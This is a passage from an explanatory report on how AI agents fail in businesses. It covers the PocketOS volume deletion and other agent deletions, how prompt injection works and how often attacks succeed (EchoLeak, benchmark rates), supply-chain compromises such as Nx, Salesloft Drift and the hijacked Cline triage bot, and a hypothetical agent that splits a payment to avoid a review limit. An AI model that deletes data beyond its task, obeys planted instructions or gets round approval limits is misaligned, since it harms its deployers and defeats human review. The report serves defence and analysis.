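Newer models are much more accurate, and the best of them are also somewhat more consistent in whether they succeed, mainly on structured work. Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They agree that this is true of a model that never fails, because its outcomes can't vary, but no model they tested came close to perfect accuracy. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. The newest models they tested were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the question remains open for later models.

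### The PocketOS deletion

The PocketOS deletion of 24 April 2026 began during a routine job in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is the account of the founder, Crane, written before the data was recovered. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a credential mismatch and, to get past it, set out to delete a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database.

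The Railway token it used for this came from a file unrelated to its task, and Crane and Railway agree that the token belonged to PocketOS. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions.

Crane and Abdelwahab differ over how narrow a Railway token could be. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab describes narrower tokens that cover a single project or one environment within it. If that is accurate, Crane was wrong about environments but had a point about operations. The tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where the holder can act, and only a separate login method for outside apps has detailed permissions. A token for managing a live service's domains would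 presumably have needed access to the live environment, which also contained the database.

The agent then sent a single delete request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send it commands. Railway's web dashboard would have delayed the deletion by 48 hours, but the API carried it out immediately. Crane complains that there was no confirmation step and no warning that the volume held live data.

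Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession. According to this text, the agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and did not check. This is plausible, but a model generates such an explanation afterward from the conversation so far, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. The text also includes a rule from the agent's instructions against destructive commands, but the quoted rule covers git, a program that tracks versions of code. Crane considers the deletion a clear breach of the agent's rules, but this rule doesn't obviously cover deleting a database volume.

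The backups seemed to have gone too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. PocketOS restored its service from a three-month-old copy. That Saturday morning, car rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters, and Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane says Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper learning of the problem.

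In this incident, the request gave little indication of the possible damage. A developer who assigns a routine job in staging has no reason to check the live database's backups first. One incident can't show how often the same agent would delete the volume in repeated runs of the same task.

### Other deletions and how people count them

In July 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it, as Rabanser and colleagues recount. The written rule that failed to prevent the deletion at PocketOS arguably left a gap, but the instructions in the Replit case covered the action.

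A developer's account from September 2026 describes a more ordinary programming error. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the developer asked the coding agent Claude Code to rebuild a mirror, or duplicate, of a project. The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own cleanup script, with a safeguard for linked folders that didn't cover the folders nested below them. In 103 seconds the script removed 55,550 files, of which 7,332 had come from an older copy, leaving a loss of 48,218. The developer had no proper backup. The only evidence is a Reddit post that the user has since deleted, so the numbers may be wrong, though a faulty cleanup script is a common mistake.

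Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS deletion, with the word "reportedly" in its title. Collections like these show what kinds of failure occur, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. The 188 cases could have come from 1.88 million tasks, at a rate of one harmful action per 10,000 tasks, or from 188 million, at a rate of one per million.

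Collections of incidents also overrepresent conspicuous failures. A deleted database is obvious and likely to attract attention, but a company may never notice that its agent paid an invoice twice, or may choose not to disclose it. Many failures therefore never enter a collection, while a striking one can appear in several. Cyera also sells security software for AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to look for cases and count them generously.

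### Whether backups and permissions are the real fault

Many engineers would say that these are ordinary failures of backup and permissions, and that the AI is incidental. An earlier loss by another Railway customer supports this view. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026, *Postgress volume lost*) deleted the wrong volume through the same API command and lost a production database. The post does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, since the 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. Large firms make such errors too. *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (The Pragmatic Engineer, 2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion fund, which kept its data only because it had a backup with another company.

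Backups greatly reduce the damage. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that a law professor asked Claude to correct page numbers in old lecture notes and returned from lunch to find a year of notes and his current syllabus deleted. He recovered the files from Dropbox, so the harm was limited to an annoying afternoon. At PocketOS, a token with narrower permissions or a delay on API deletions would probably have prevented most of the harm. Railway (2026) has since added the 48-hour delay to its API, which protects customers from runaway scripts as well as agents.

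The objection is right about the size of the loss, but it doesn't explain why anyone deleted anything. The customer on 13 April had decided to remove one of two volumes and picked the wrong one. At PocketOS, the task didn't require deleting anything. The token had been in its file without causing harm, and a developer who ran into the same mismatch would probably have asked a colleague or corrected the credential.

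Backups also restore only what a company still controls. The manufacturer can recover a deleted supplier record from last night's backup, but if its purchasing agent pays $4,600 to the wrong supplier, the manufacturer has to ask that supplier for the money back.

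## How text that an agent reads can turn it against its organisation

In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs no password, because the agent acts as a "confused deputy" and uses its own access on the attacker's behalf. An email to a purchasing agent may be enough for a criminal to arrange a $4,600 payment. Unlike most suppliers paid by mistake, the criminal won't return the money.

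The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. By December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranked the attack first on its list of risks to language-model applications. That month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, a technical director there, attributes the problem to how developers build these applications. He says they join their own instructions to outside text, then treat the model's response as if the model had kept the two apart.

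### Instructions and data in one stream

Engineers often take prompt injection for a new form of SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a website asks a customer for a surname and pastes the answer into a command that looks up an account. An attacker can type part of a command instead of a surname, and the database will run it.

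A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer writes the command in advance, with a gap for the surname, and the program sends the surname separately. The database fixes the command before it handles the surname, so it can only compare whatever is in the gap with the names on file.

A language model has no such gap. The purchasing agent's model receives the supplier's email and the deployer's instructions as one text, and predicts the next token, or short piece of text, from all of it. A label marking the start of the email is just more tokens. Developers can train a model to give less weight to orders that follow such a label, which makes attacks fail more often, but a persuasive enough passage can still outweigh the label. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models treat as genuine instructions,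 according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

The agent can't ignore every request in an email, because many are legitimate, such as a supplier's request to order before its factory closes. Filters for known attack phrases don't help much, since an attacker can keep rewording a malicious request.

David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. OpenAI conceded in the same month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. David C advises deployers to imagine an attacker with direct access to every tool the model can call, and not to use a language model if they couldn't tolerate the remaining risk. SQL injection attacks peaked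 around 2010, more than a decade after researchers first described them, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches from AI features.

### From a supplier's email to a changed bank account

Suppose a criminal takes over a supplier's mailbox and writes to the manufacturer about a late delivery. Most of the message is ordinary, but one passage presents a change of bank account as part of the routine for dealing with the message. The criminal can hide this passage from human readers, as in David C's example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV to get an interview.

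The agent opens the email because a planner has asked about late deliveries. After reading it, the agent calls the tool for editing supplier records and enters the criminal's account number. The agent's credential allows such edits, so the database saves the new number. The agent then tells the planner when the delivery will arrive. Unless it also mentions the edit, the planner has no reason to look for one.

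No money moves until a week later, when the real supplier sends a $4,600 invoice for bearings that the factory did receive. The invoice is genuine and within the agent's limit, so nothing stops the agent from paying it, and the money goes to the criminal. Every later payment to that supplier does too, until someone notices. If eight invoices of this size fall due before the supplier asks where its money is, the loss is $36,800.

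The criminal's text could also reach the agent second-hand, in another agent's summary of the email.

David C quotes a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A supplier can't edit the manufacturer's records, so under this rule an agent reading a supplier's email couldn't either. The rule would have stopped this fraud, but because a supplier can't place the manufacturer's orders, the agent would also have to leave ordering to a person or to a separate program that never reads the email.

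### The three conditions for data theft

The bank fraud required only an outsider's text and permission to edit records. Stealing data also requires a way to send it out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that together make theft possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a channel that can carry data out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

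The purchasing agent meets all three conditions, since it can see every supplier's prices, reads email from outsiders and sends email itself. The agent needs incoming email to find out that a factory is closing, and it needs the prices to choose between quotes. But it has no reason to write to strangers or load web pages from unknown addresses, so the manufacturer could limit it to the addresses of approved suppliers and lose almost nothing.

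For an agent that has to deal with outsiders, limiting who it can send information to will usually disrupt the business least. But a dishonest supplier on the approved list could still plant instructions that make the agent reply with a competitor's quote. To prevent that, a buyer would have to check outgoing messages, or the program would have to keep competitors' quotes out of the text the agent reads when it answers a supplier.

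The easiest condition to remove depends on the agent's job. An agent that studies public websites for market news can work without the company's private files, and one that answers staff questions about holiday rules doesn't need email from outside the company.

Some of the ways stolen data can leave a company are easier to overlook than email. For example, when a program loads an image from the web, it sends a request to an outside server, and the address in that request can contain stolen text.

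### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot that they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Microsoft finalised a patch in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

The attack began with one email from outside the company. The employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the email, the instructions in the email could make Copilot's answer send private data to the attacker's server. Ravia (2025), in the Aim Labs report that Willison's post discusses, says the attack could have leaked anything in the text the model was working from, including the chat history, any messages and documents Copilot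 had retrieved, and the names of the user and the organisation. A file that the search hadn't retrieved would have been out of reach on that occasion.

Microsoft already had defences against both malicious text from outsiders and data leaks. A classifier, trained to recognise prompt injections, missed the email because it was worded as a message to its human recipient. Copilot also removed links to outside sites and restricted where images could come from, but the researchers got past both measures. Ravia says no setting available to a customer's administrators could have prevented the attack.

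TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Ravia reports its confirmation that no customers were affected. Outsiders cannot check this, because only Microsoft can search the records of its service. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* calls it the first real-world exploit of its kind, presumably because it worked on a live product. There is no evidence that criminals used it.

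The patch closed one route, but the model still had no boundary between instructions and data. In 2026 Microsoft fixed another flaw in Copilot. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes it, in nearly the same terms used for EchoLeak, as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network.

In EchoLeak, an email caused an assistant to use its search and its answer against the company. A similar email could also cause an agent to misuse any tools it had for changing records or paying invoices.

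### How often attacks succeed

The newest comparison of models from different developers is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in late 2026. Gray Swan collects attacks in public contests, where people compete for prizes by trying to break models whose names they don't know. It keeps its test items private so developers can't train on them.

The tracker measures prompt injection by how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks. iAfrica gives rates of 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate was 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A deployer that replaced the most resistant of these models with the least resistant would raise an attacker's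 chance of success about fortyfold on this test.

Anthropic published a similar comparison in July 2026. According to TechFeed, Anthropic built the test with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, and it has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and screen control. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time on one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15, compared with 0.5 and 5.5 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5 percent of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had an interest in this result and helped to design the test, but Gray Swan's later ranking also puts Anthropic's models near the top.

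The success rate of attacks on the same model can vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed straight into a chat rarely worked, but those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Scores for chat or coding are therefore a poor guide to the risk for a company whose agent reads suppliers' email.

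Additional safeguards around the model also lower the rate of successful attacks. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded in 7.03 percent of attempts without them and 2.09 percent with them. That test used an automated attacker that adapts to the model's responses, which may be why the rates are so much higher than the 0.5 percent in Anthropic's comparison. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios in browser tests of Opus 5.

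An agent that resists every attack in a test can still be vulnerable to one designed specifically for it. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Auto Mode, a setting in which its coding agent Claude Code runs commands after an automatic check instead of asking the user. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and every attack failed. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for the product, and it worked roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample.

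Both results can be correct. Ten runs of one scenario mostly repeat the same evidence, so the 720 runs are closer to 72 separate trials. Even if those 72 were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of up to about 4 percent could still have produced no successes. And they weren't a random sample, because testers can include only attacks they have thought of. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research suggesting that a large collection of attacks may also contain the same one many times, so 1,130 attacks may test far fewer than 1,130 weaknesses.

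The security vendor PromptArmor tests agents on longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5 percent attack success rate against the same model contradicts that claim, but both results indicate that the model can be vulnerable.

### Why a 1 percent success rate matters

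An attacker can keep sending emails, and the chance that at least one succeeds grows with each attempt, as it does with an agent's own rare errors. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 14 percent after 15 attempts, just over 50 percent after 69, 63 percent after 100 and 95 percent after about 300. An attacker could send 300 emails at almost no cost, and a busy purchasing department might not notice three a day for 100 days.

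Measured rates rise more slowly than that. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and VentureBeat and Schneier give comparable figures for newer ones. The last column shows the rates we would expect from the single-attempt rate if attempts were independent.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
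|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Successful attacks probably cluster on particular scenarios, much as agents' ordinary errors cluster on particular tasks. An agent that gives way to 1 percent of attacks on average could therefore almost never fail at one company but fail within a week at another.

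Clustering doesn't help companies as a group. An attacker who sends one email to each of 10,000 companies, with an average success rate of 1 percent, can expect about 100 successes however the failures cluster. Attackers can also rent or download the models that companies use, build a similar agent, and try hundreds of versions of an email in private. The first email that the manufacturer receives may be one that already worked in testing. A company can't see attempts made on someone else's computer, so it would miss them even if it watched for failed tool calls while an attacker refines an attack, as David C suggests.

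### The manipulated agent and the deceived employee

According to Lang (2026), OpenAI began in March 2026 to compare prompt injection to social engineering, which is the manipulation of employees by deceit, most commonly through deceptive messages (phishing). The comparison fits recent attacks better than early ones. Lang describes a malicious email that looked like routine company correspondence, and the EchoLeak email similarly read like a message to a person.

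The anti-phishing measures that carry over best to agents are those that still work after the deception has succeeded. Many companies telephone a supplier, on a number they already have, before changing its bank details. This would stop the fraud against the manufacturer whether a clerk or an agent had read the email, as long as someone other than the agent made the call. Requiring a second approver for large transfers, which might have saved Arup's $25 million, helps in the same way. Developers can also mark outside text for a model, much as companies put warning banners on outside email for staff. David C cites Microsoft research in which this marking made injection harder, though not impossible.

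Security training that works for staff transfers poorly to agents. An employee who falls for a fake phishing email may be more suspicious next time and may warn colleagues. An agent starts its next run with the same model and instructions, so it is no warier than before unless someone changes them or it has saved a note. The developer can retrain the model, but training on more attacks doesn't necessarily help. Zorz reports that it left agents easier to hijack. Warning staff about suspicious links also doesn't stop attacks like EchoLeak, which don't require anyone to click.

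The Arup employee falsely believed that the request came from the chief financial officer, whereas an agent can correctly identify an email as coming from an outside supplier and still treat a sentence in it as an order. Checking the sender, which is central to defence against phishing, therefore protects an agent less than it protects a person. An honest supplier might forward a document in which someone else has planted an odd instruction in the small print, which a clerk would probably ignore but an agent might follow.

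An injection that works on one agent will probably work on others with the same model and a similar set-up, whereas a trick that fools one clerk may fail with the next. But a vendor can repair every copy of an agent at once, as Microsoft did with Copilot, and no company can retrain all its staff that quickly. The manufacturer could also withdraw its agent's permission to edit bank details without making the agent any worse at ordering bearings.

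## How agents are compromised through software suppliers

An attack by email works only if the purchasing agent's model follows the planted instruction. A criminal who breaks into one of the agent's software suppliers may not need to manipulate the model, because the agent may already run that supplier's code, or the supplier may hold a token that gives access to the manufacturer's systems.

### What the supply chain contains

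An agent's software supply chain is everything that other organisations provide to make it work. The manufacturer wrote the purchasing agent's instructions but probably little else. It would rent the model from one company and download the framework from another. The framework is the program that runs the tools and holds the credentials. Connectors and skills would come from several more companies. Most of these parts also depend on code packages, which are ready-made software that programmers download from public registries such as npm. Some suppliers instead run a service on their own servers and hold tokens that give it access to their customers' systems.

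| Part | What its supplier could change | What its supplier could see |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How the agent responds to a given request | All the text the agent sends it, if the supplier hosts the model |
| Framework | Which actions run and which checks apply | Anything the agent handles, including credentials, if the code sends it back |
| Connector | The tool's description, actions and results | The requests and data that pass through it |
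| Skill | Instructions the agent follows and code it runs | Files the agent can open, if the skill has it send them out |
| Code package | Whatever runs when someone installs or uses it | Files and keys on the same computer, if the code sends them out |
| Outside service | Any record its tokens allow it to edit | Any record its tokens allow it to read |

An honest supplier would abuse almost none of this, but a thief who takes over the supplier's account gets the same opportunities.

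Connectors and skills can also do harm through wording alone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. If the purchasing agent has two currency converters, the supplier of one could get most of the conversions by describing its tool as more accurate. The agencies also warn of squatting, which means publishing a malicious tool or agent under a name close to that of a legitimate one.

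Attackers can exploit this supply chain in three ways. They can poison a component that the agent or its computer loads, steal the tokens that a vendor holds for its customers, or get an agent itself to install or publish unsafe code.

### A poisoned package: Nx

Programmers use Nx to build and test software, and install its packages about 6 million times a week. In *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner gives the Nx team's account of an attack on 26 August 2025. Attackers stole the team's npm publishing token and used it to publish malicious versions of several packages, which stayed on npm for four hours.

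The theft began when an automated check on the project ran part of the title of a proposed code change as a command. An old GitHub default gave the check permission to alter the whole project. GitHub had made read-only access the default for new projects in February 2023 but did not change the setting for existing projects.

When someone installed a malicious version of Nx, a script collected tokens and other secrets from the computer and posted them publicly under the victim's GitHub account. The script also looked for AI coding agents, including Claude and Gemini, and prompted them to find more files worth stealing. These agents were already on the computer, unrelated to Nx, and had access to the owner's files.

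Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the script leaked the secrets of more than 1,700 users. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private code repositories public. According to SecurityWeek, these came from at least 480 accounts, roughly 300 of which belonged to organisations. In a later attack, attackers used two compromised accounts to publish more than 500 repositories from a single organisation.

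The AI agents contributed little to these losses. About half of the victims had one installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and a default limit on which folders Gemini could open blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned harmless files. Overall, the agents delivered files in under a quarter of cases, and Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets among 20,000 files. The script's ordinary code did far more damage, and the attack leaked over 2,000 verified secrets in total. But the attackers rewrote their request to the agents during those four hours, so they evidently thought the method was worth improving.

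The danger lasted much longer than four hours. Almost 90 percent of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, more than a day after GitHub had taken down the leaked secrets. GitHub revoked most of them over the next two days. Wiz contacted over 50 major organisations, and the vast majority had not known they were affected. The leaks were often in employees' own GitHub accounts, which their employers' logs did not cover.

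### A vendor that held customers' tokens: Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. The Record reports that Salesloft acquired Drift the year before the breach, and that companies typically integrate it with their other systems. These often include Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift connected to these systems with OAuth tokens, which let one service use another on a customer's behalf without a password.

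In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Salesloft says that the thieves were in its GitHub account from March to June 2025. They later got into Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services and took the customers' tokens without needing to manipulate the chatbot.

CyberScoop notes that Salesloft did not explain how the thieves had entered the GitHub account. *Commitment to Customer Security* (BrynjaHill, 2025), a post on Salesloft's customer forum, says the company afterwards added controls to keep secrets out of its source code and removed ways into the code that bypassed its central login. These changes suggest where Salesloft saw weaknesses, but don't establish that the thieves used them.

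*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of Salesforce data, which they searched for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

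Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, published an account of how its data was stolen. The thieves first logged in to its Salesforce records on 12 August. They spent several days counting records and studying how the support team worked, and on 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare heard about the problem only on 23 August, three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens, but it was able to reconstruct the theft from other logs. The stolen text included 104 Cloudflare access tokens. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

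Estimates of how many companies the theft affected vary widely. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations, while in September The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 that had confirmed an impact. The larger figure may include companies that had no data stolen, and the smaller one excludes any affected company that was slow or unwilling to confirm.

A company's loss also depended on what it had connected to Drift. Elastic found that its Salesforce records were untouched but that the email integration had exposed one account. Sophos (2025) used Drift without a direct connection to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Secureworks, which the same advisory covers, had shut down Drift and all its integrations in April, four months before the thefts.

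### An agent that opened the way to an unsafe release: Cline

Cline is a coding agent that programmers install from npm. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), an unauthorised party used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 on 17 February 2026. The release differed from the genuine software only by an added script that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

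The release stayed up for about eight hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). It affected only the command-line version of Cline, and the company said it had seen no malicious behaviour in the package. Cline then published a clean version and revoked the token.

An AI agent had helped the attacker get that token. According to the security blog grith.ai, quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), Cline's project used an AI bot to sort incoming bug reports. The attacker put instructions in the title of a report, and the bot carried them out. The bot acted as a confused deputy, which let the attacker publish the unsafe release.

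This attack and the one on Nx both started with a title that an outsider wrote. At Nx, a conventional program ran the title as a command, which engineers can prevent completely by handling titles only as data. At Cline, a language model read the title, and no equivalent fix exists for models.

Cline may have had a chance to prevent the attack. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) recounts that the researcher Adnan Khan published the weakness on 9 February, after Cline had not responded to his reports. The attack came eight days later. That timing makes it plausible that the attacker learnt the method from Khan's post, but doesn't prove it.

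LWN reported 4,000 compromised machines in its headline but about 4,000 downloads in the article. The number of machines may be lower, because a company's automated systems can download the same package many times. Nobody has published a count of the organisations affected or reported data stolen from people who installed the release. However, the release also installed an agent that they hadn't chosen, with full access to their computers.

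An agent can also install unsafe code without being manipulated. According to Recorded Future's *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI* (2026), agents may choose a malicious package that imitates a legitimate one, much as human developers do. They may also request a package that doesn't exist, because a language model can invent a plausible name. In "slopsquatting", an attacker publishes malicious code under an invented name and waits for an agent to request it. Attackers exploit mistyped names in a similar way, but invented names could be easier to guess because agents that share a model may all invent the same one.

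Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, describes a hypothetical case in which a coding agent downloads a package containing a backdoor, fails to spot it because its threat data is out of date, and deploys the package to production. The case is credible, but it is not evidence of how often this happens.

### Why one compromise reaches many firms

An attacker who wanted the Salesforce records of 700 companies would normally have to steal credentials from every company, each with different defences. Salesloft kept its customers' tokens together, so one break-in was enough. Compromising a popular package gives an attacker similar reach. Programmers and automated systems install Nx about 6 million times a week, or about 143,000 times in an average four hours. Many of those installs would have fetched older, safe versions, which is one reason far fewer than 143,000 users lost secrets.

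The damage can spread to companies that never dealt with the supplier. Cloudflare's customers had sometimes pasted tokens into support messages, so the theft exposed some customers whether or not they used Drift. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce records, the thieves tested a token that belonged to a Cloudflare customer. The token was invalid, and Cloudflare doesn't know where they got it, but says it may have come from another Drift customer.

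A company therefore has to find out what its suppliers' suppliers use. After the breach, Sophos asked three of the companies that handle data for it whether the theft had affected them. When Sophos published its advisory, two had said no and the third had not yet replied.

### A supplier with an insider's access

Companies usually manage suppliers and insiders separately. A purchasing or legal team checks a supplier before signing the contract, and a security team monitors how staff use their accounts. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agents as Both Third-Party Risk and Insider Threat* argues that AI agents erase this division, because an outside chatbot becomes an insider as soon as a token gives it access to customer data.

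Customers of Salesloft, which supplied the Drift website chatbot, could ask about its security but not control it. Drift's token worked inside their Salesforce accounts much as an employee's login would, and the theft looked to Salesforce like requests from an approved application. A questionnaire sent to Salesloft in 2024 could not have revealed the 2025 break-in. Monitoring Drift's account might have revealed the export, but only if someone had considered a chatbot's account worth watching.

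There is less support for the claim that the division is new, or that AI erased it. CISA's definition of an insider already includes vendors and repair staff, and any program with a stored token could have exposed the same records. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software for agents, also says that a compromised agent can steal in minutes what might take a person hours or days. But at Cloudflare, thieves with a stolen token took three minutes using an ordinary bulk-export feature, with no agent making any of the decisions.

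Its warning about agents that call other agents is more specific to AI. In one example, a company's finance agent asks an outside pricing service for market data. The service starts a second agent, which then works inside the company's network with the finance agent's credentials. This could happen only if the finance agent or its framework passed those credentials along, which a request for prices wouldn't require. If that happened, the company would have let in a supplier's agent that it had never checked.

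### What inventories, approved lists, fixed versions and signatures catch

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a registry of third-party components and a software bill of materials, a list of the parts inside a piece of software. Such a list is most useful after a supplier announces a problem. A company that knew which computers had the affected Nx versions could have started replacing the tokens on them immediately. But a list of code packages wouldn't include Drift, which ran on Salesloft's servers, so the inventory also has to record outside services and what each token can access. Elastic received no notice that the breach had affected it, but it knew it used Drift and began checking.

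An approved list prevents an agent from installing anything the company hasn't accepted. It works well against imitations and invented names, because neither would be on the list. It would not have stopped the attacks on Nx, Drift or Cline, since the attackers misused genuine products that customers had good reason to approve.

The agencies therefore advise companies to approve particular versions as well as names. If a company fixes, or pins, the version it uses, its computers won't fetch new releases automatically. A company that had pinned Nx or Cline to an earlier version would have been safe unless it chose to update during those few hours. A rule to wait one day before installing any release would also have worked, because both attacks lasted less than a day. But pinned packages don't receive security fixes automatically either, and a waiting period delays urgent fixes. Pinning also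 has to cover everything a package installs. The script in the Cline release, for example, fetched the newest version of OpenClaw.

A signature can show who published a package, and a provenance record can show which project and automated process built it. The malicious Nx packages had no provenance record, which is how the Nx team recognised that they hadn't come from its normal process. But npm still let people install them. Provenance records would have protected users only if their own software had rejected packages without one.

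Provenance doesn't establish that code is safe. The Nx attackers stole the project's publishing token by starting its publishing process. If they had also released their packages through that process, the packages might have carried a genuine provenance record. The Nx team now requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor. Nx and Cline have also replaced their stored publishing tokens with a method that ties each release to the project's automated process, so there is no long-lived token to steal.

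All of these checks work best on a file that stays the same after someone has examined it. A connector often leads to a service on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can change that service without sending the customer a new file. Suppose that in March the manufacturer approves a currency converter, checks its supplier, pins its version and verifies its signature. In June an attacker takes over the converter supplier's server and rewrites the tool's description to require a supplier's bank details along with each amount. The connector installed at the manufacturer hasn't changed, so its name, version and signature still pass the checks. The agent reads the new description at the start of its next run and may begin to send the bank details.

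The manufacturer could save a copy of the description it approved and block the tool whenever the text changes. That would catch this attack, but it would also interrupt work each time the supplier corrected a spelling mistake. An attacker could still leave the description alone and put instructions in the results, which can't be checked against a saved copy because exchange rates change every day. For a connector like this one, the framework could reject any result that isn't a number. But a connector that returns emails or contracts has to pass on free text, and no earlier inspection can show what that text will contain.

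## Agents that go beyond their authority in pursuit of a task

An agent can take a step its deployer never approved because the step helps achieve the goal the deployer set, even when no outsider has interfered and the agent has made no slip. Suppose the manufacturer tells its purchasing agent to pay every approved invoice on time. An invoice for $9,200 falls due on a day when the only manager who can approve payments above $5,000 is away, so the agent splits it into two payments of $4,600. The supplier gets the right amount on time, and the payment system accepts both payments because each is below the limit. But nobody reviewed the payment, even though the manufacturer set the limit so that a person would review large ones.

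The two payments stayed within the agent's permissions. In several incidents that came to light in 2026, agents exceeded theirs by breaking into other organisations' systems to finish a task.

### Goals that leave limits unstated

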